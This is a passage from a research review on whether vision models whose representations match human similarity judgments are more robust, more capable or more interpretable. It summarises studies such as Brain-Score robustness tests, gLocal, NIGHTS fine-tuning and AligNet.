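The word "adversarial" covers two different tests. The first uses the photographs in ImageNet-A. People classify about 90% of them correctly, but models fail for reasons such as relying on the background, for example by predicting a shovel wherever there is snow. The second is an adversarial attack, in which someone starts with an image x that the model classifies correctly and computes a small change to its pixels that makes the model err. The attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the model's error on the altered image x + δ, while no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount ε. The altered image usually looks the same to a person.

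Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested only the unaltered photographs. In an early version of their abstract, they wrote that highly aligned models were more robust to "adversarial attacks", but the NeurIPS version has "natural adversarial attacks". Leaving out "natural" makes it easy to mistake the finding for one about security.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether more aligned models better resist deliberate attacks. They took 118 models from Brain-Score, a public platform that compares vision models with brains and behaviour, and measured alignment with its 106 benchmarks. They then attacked each model at three strengths with AutoAttack, a standard set of four methods. Average alignment was only weakly related to resistance. The workshop version, published in January 2026 with 144 models and 105 benchmarks, has somewhat lower figures. The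 table shows how much of the variance in resistance each kind of score explains.

| Average score | Weakest attack | Medium attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain activity | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Performance on recognition tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Recognition performance predicted resistance to the two weaker attacks better than either kind of similarity to biological vision did. Even the strongest attack was mild. It changed each pixel by at most one step on the 0-to-255 scale, a quarter of the limit security researchers commonly use.

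Some individual benchmarks predicted resistance to attacks much better than the averages did. Models resisted attacks more when their responses to texture were closer to those of the visual cortex, and when they classified objects by shape where shape and texture conflicted. Hoak and colleagues call these strong predictors, but the scale on their chart of correlations goes no higher than 0.4. The most resistant models also had very similar benchmark scores. Some models in the sample had adversarial training, meaning they were trained on attacked images, and a small group of these may account for much of the pattern.

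These results are compatible with the ImageNet-A finding, because resisting attacks and recognising odd photographs are different skills. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training, the standard defence against attacks, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. The studies also define alignment differently. Sucholutsky and Griffiths used similarity judgments, while most of Brain-Score's behavioural benchmarks test recognition, often of distorted images, and only one uses the THINGS odd-one-out answers. A model could match people's similarity judgments and recognise a dragonfly from an unusual angle, but still fail when an attacker alters a few pixels.

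### Whether attack-resistant models see categories as people do

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether, conversely, models that resist attacks agree with people. Their senior author, Tal Golan, also co-wrote the simulation study of fitted transformations. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of their four adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, with one choosing, say, a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. The final set had 1,008 pictures, each with ten human answers.

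On pictures designed to make them disagree with another model, the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is chance level. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. The design did not force the models down to chance either, since a simulated model whose category probabilities matched people's scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

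Searching for a model's own weak points is a severe test, and the researchers also tested 17 other attack-resistant models that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with people in 60.7% to 73.2% of cases, against a ceiling of about 86 to 88%. On average, a model agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, models that were more resistant to attack or had more parameters did not agree with people significantly more often.

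Reznik and colleagues attribute the gap to adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its answer constant for images very close to each training photograph. Two models can both do this and still draw the line between lions and race cars in different places, because the training doesn't directly constrain their answers for images far from any photograph, many of which people judge consistently.

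The study measured choices between categories rather than similarity judgments, and it included no ordinary classifiers for comparison. So adversarial training may still bring models somewhat closer to people, as several earlier studies of other kinds of agreement suggest, but leave a gap of at least 12 points on these pictures.

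## Does making a model more human-aligned improve it?

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model, tests cause and effect better than comparing different models. Researchers take one model, adjust it until its representations fit human similarity judgments better, and compare it with the original. The architecture, size and original training data stay the same, so none of them can explain a difference. The test still needs controls, because extra training can change a model even when the training signal doesn't come from people.

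### gLocal

The usual training objectives do little to constrain how broad categories relate to one another. A classifier must separate tabby cats from every other class, but its objective doesn't require tabbies to be closer to other cats than to raccoons. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, tried to add this global structure using the THINGS odd-one-out answers.

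They first tried a "naive" transformation, a linear map much like the 2022 probe, which leaves the model unchanged. It raised a large CLIP model's odd-one-out accuracy from 46.7% to 60.1%, but lowered its average accuracy in few-shot tests with five examples per class from 67.7% to 47.6%.

The map had destroyed local structure, meaning the fine differences between similar images. Only 12.2% of ImageNet test images kept the same nearest neighbour. The cosine distance between curry and scrambled egg fell from 0.30 to 0.005. THINGS triplets are random, so people judging them seldom have to compare two dishes, and fitting a map to those judgments does little to keep dishes apart.

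The team's solution, gLocal, chooses the map W that minimises

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ ‖W − cI‖².

L_global measures how badly the map predicts the human answers. The team used a softmax to turn each ImageNet image's similarities to other images into probabilities, and L_local grows as the map changes those probabilities. The last term penalises differences between W and cI, a map that rescales every dimension equally and so keeps relative similarities the same. The weights α and λ set the balance between these terms.

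With gLocal, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour and few-shot accuracy rose to 69.9%. Odd-one-out accuracy was 60.1%, the same as with the naive map. Two versions of one model were therefore equally aligned on THINGS but differed by 22 points in few-shot accuracy, which is strong evidence that high alignment alone is not enough for good few-shot learning.

The gains were largest on tasks that depend on broad categories. Entity-13 groups ImageNet classes into 13 categories and tests models on subclasses absent from the training examples. CLIP's accuracy on it rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. CLIP's average score for spotting images that don't belong to a given class (anomaly detection) rose from 90.2 to 95.2 out of 100. Two CLIP models trained on other data lost about half a point on CIFAR-100 and one point on a texture dataset. Models trained only on ImageNet improved on the broad categories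 but hardly at all elsewhere, perhaps because they had not learned the concepts people use.

As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted gLocal to triplet answers that did not come from people. The resulting map either changed nothing or made performance much worse. So fitting just any triplets does not help, but sensible answers from another model might work as well as human ones.

### Fine-tuning on NIGHTS

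Isola's group at MIT changed the models' weights and used a different kind of judgment. Their NIGHTS dataset has 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images, each with a reference image and two variations. The variations show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or number of objects. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference, and the group kept only triplets with six to ten unanimous answers. They had collected NIGHTS for DreamSim, a tool that measures image similarity, and then asked whether the same training gives better general-purpose representations.

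They used a hinge loss, which penalises a model until it prefers the variation people chose by a fixed margin. With distance d defined as one minus cosine similarity, the loss for one triplet is

loss = max(0, 0.05 − (d_rejected − d_chosen)).

Suppose the chosen variation is 0.28 from the reference and the rejected one is 0.30. The gap is 0.02, which is 0.03 short of the required 0.05, so the loss is 0.03. Training pulls the chosen image closer and pushes the rejected one away until the gap reaches 0.05, after which the triplet has no further effect. The group trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For tasks that need detail about each part of an image, they also included the average representation of the image's patches in the loss.

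To count objects in an image, the group looked up the most similar images with known counts. Across six models, the fine-tuned version made smaller errors in 35 of 36 comparisons. It also did better in 27 of 36 comparisons on estimating depth and 16 of 20 on segmentation, which labels every pixel. All four exceptions in segmentation came from DINOv2, on datasets that its original training had drawn on. Every model also got better at matching customers' photographs of clothes to shop photographs. These tallies measure the consistency of the gains but not their size, and many of the comparisons apply several measures to the same model and dataset.

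The representations also helped a separate vision-language model, OpenFlamingo, with few-shot classification. For each new image, the group retrieved the three most similar labelled images and put them in the prompt. OpenFlamingo classified more accurately when the group used a fine-tuned model to retrieve them, even for medical images and game scenes. The same was true of IDEFICS2, another vision-language model.

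However, accuracy on standard natural-image datasets mostly fell when the group trained simple classifiers directly on the representations. They suggest that training on NIGHTS makes models put images that look alike close together, even when they belong to different categories. Results on satellite, medical and simulated images were mixed.

The group then repeated the training with triplets from several other sources, using 13,900 from each, the same number as in the NIGHTS training set. THINGS triplets made counting and clothing retrieval worse. ImageNet triplets, with two images from one class and one from another, made little difference, as did human judgments of small distorted patches. Extra training alone therefore can't explain the gains. Exposure to computer-generated images can't explain them either, since SynCLR, a model originally trained on such images, also improved.

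More tuning was not always better. Clothing retrieval improved quickly, then declined after about 1,000 training steps, though it stayed above the original level.

### AligNet

Human judgments are expensive, and the THINGS odd-one-out task covers only 1,854 images. For AligNet, which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used a model to produce many more judgments. They first fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS answers for a teacher model, Google's image/text model SigLIP-So400m. They used estimated probabilities for each answer rather than single choices, so the teacher could also learn where people disagree. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

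The team then clustered ImageNet's images using the teacher's transformed representations. They drew about ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability that each pair in a triplet was the closest.

Finally, they fine-tuned other models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. The loss for a triplet is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over the three pairs, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. It is zero when p and q are equal for every pair. If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss is about 0.20. A further penalty keeps the student's weights near their original values.

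AligNet made very different models similarly human-aligned, with odd-one-out accuracies on THINGS between 59.4% and 62.5%. On the coarse-grained triplets in Levels, the AligNet-trained models matched the majority answer 65.7% to 68.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% for individual people and 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fine-grained alignment improved less, and it didn't improve at all for DINOv1.

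Performance improved too. One-shot accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural adversarial examples, rose for every model in the main comparison, by up to 9.5 points. All models also did better on the four BREEDS benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model trained on some dog breeds recognises others as dogs. But the SigLIP students became slightly worse on corrupted images and artistic renditions, and SigLIP 2, a stronger successor, gained little or nothing on variants of ImageNet.

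The human judgments explain only part of the improvement. A student also learns from a powerful teacher, so the team repeated the procedure without fitting the teacher to THINGS. Most of the one-shot improvement remained. The human-aligned teacher gave higher accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations, a small but statistically significant advantage. This comparison measured only one-shot accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the human judgments contributed on ImageNet-A or BREEDS. The teacher model improved on BREEDS when the team fine-tuned it on AligNet, which suggests that the human judgments matter there.

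AligNet also reversed the effect of size among the ImageNet-trained vision transformers. The smallest had been the most aligned on THINGS, but after tuning, the small, base and large models scored 59.4%, 60.5% and 60.8%. The larger models also improved more in average accuracy with ten examples per class, with gains of 2.4, 6.3 and 8.3 points respectively. Larger models may therefore be better at learning human similarity structure, even if they don't learn it from ordinary training, though this evidence comes from a single model family.

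| Method | Human judgments | What improved | What worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| gLocal | THINGS | Few-shot learning and anomaly detection, mainly for image/text models | CIFAR-100 and textures, slightly, for two CLIP models |
| Fine-tuning by Isola's group | NIGHTS | Counting, retrieval, depth and segmentation | Classification of natural images |
| AligNet | THINGS, extended to ImageNet by a teacher model | One-shot learning, ImageNet-A and BREEDS | Corrupted images and renditions, slightly, for SigLIP |

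### Why THINGS judgments both helped and harmed

Isola's group found that training on the human judgments in THINGS made models worse, while Muttenthaler's team used them to improve models with gLocal and AligNet. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Muttenthaler's team also made models worse when they used the judgments directly. The naive transformation cut CLIP's few-shot accuracy by 20 points. In the AligNet study, the team fine-tuned DINOv1 and SigLIP on THINGS triplets without a teacher, and one-shot ImageNet accuracy fell below the original model's in almost every setting they tried.

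The tuning method is the best-supported explanation. The gLocal experiments tested it by keeping the model and judgments the same and comparing results with and without the terms that preserve the original representation. LoRA limits how a model's weights can change, but the hinge loss has no term that preserves similarities between other images.

The amount of data explains less. Direct tuning failed for Isola's group with 13,900 THINGS triplets, but it also failed for Muttenthaler's team, which had 4.7 million human answers. AligNet kept most of its benefit when the team cut either the number of synthetic triplets or the number of images by a factor of 100. The choice of triplets mattered more, since random ones worked consistently worse than those drawn from clusters. The team suspects that learning from probabilities instead of single answers also helped, but its comparison with direct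 tuning changed the images, the triplets and the loss at once.

Different target tasks may explain some of the conflict. Isola's group suggests that THINGS judgments are too abstract for counting or retrieval, which depend on visual details that people can ignore when picking the odd one out among an aeroplane, an elephant and a football. The gLocal study offers some support, though only from a visual inspection of the nearest neighbours of nine images. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the naive map seemed to have discarded everything except meaning, while gLocal had kept pose, colour and number.

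Differences in target tasks can't fully explain the results, because Isola's group found that tuning DINO on THINGS triplets also reduced its accuracy on several classification datasets, where judgments about categories should help. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to tune the same model on THINGS and on NIGHTS, with and without preserving its original structure, and test every version on both classification and counting.

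### Predicting human choices

Demircan and colleagues used their two learning tasks to independently test gLocal, DreamSim and Harmonization, a method that trains classifiers to rely on the parts of an image that people marked as important. They compared each tuned model with a baseline of the same architecture and training data.

None of the three methods consistently improved the prediction of people's choices. Some gLocal and Harmonization models did better than their baselines, but DreamSim made predictions worse. On average, though, Harmonization and gLocal raised accuracy on the tasks themselves, so a model can become better at learning a rule without making choices more like a person's.

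The gLocal models had an advantage here because the tasks were built from THINGS, but they still didn't improve consistently. This is a reason not to treat alignment as a single quantity that carries over from one task to another. Across the ready-made models, agreement with the NIGHTS judgments did not correlate with success at predicting choices in the learning tasks, and agreement with the data behind Harmonization correlated negatively (−0.48). Demircan's group did not test AligNet.

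### Understanding a model's features

Human alignment might also make a model easier for people to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this on six vision transformers. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into many features, only a few of them active at once. After seeing examples of what activated a feature, people either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described it in words. The researchers analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

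Models that agreed better with people on THINGS had more interpretable features. The rank correlations were 0.84 for the clicking task and 0.85 for how well descriptions fitted the images. For NIGHTS they were −0.41 and −0.47, neither statistically significant. Fine-grained alignment on Levels also had no clear relationship with interpretability. In a related conference paper, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), Colin, Oliver and Serre add that fine-grained alignment was high for all their models, which leaves little variation that could predict interpretability.

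These correlations are fragile because they are based on only six models. They also seem to conflict with the AligNet data. In the interpretability study, a supervised vision transformer's features were the easiest to locate and DINOv2's were the hardest, so a correlation of 0.84 means the supervised model must also have ranked above DINOv2 on THINGS. But in the AligNet study, DINOv2's original accuracy on THINGS was 51.2%, compared with 34.9% for a supervised transformer of the same size. The two teams may have used different versions of the supervised model or measured alignment differently.

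Colin and colleagues suggest training models on odd-one-out judgments to make their features easier to understand. Alignment on THINGS predicted interpretability no better than did the concentration of a feature's activity in one part of an image, which had a correlation of 0.91 for the clicking task. Their study compared existing models, so testing the suggestion would require measuring the same model's features before and after tuning.
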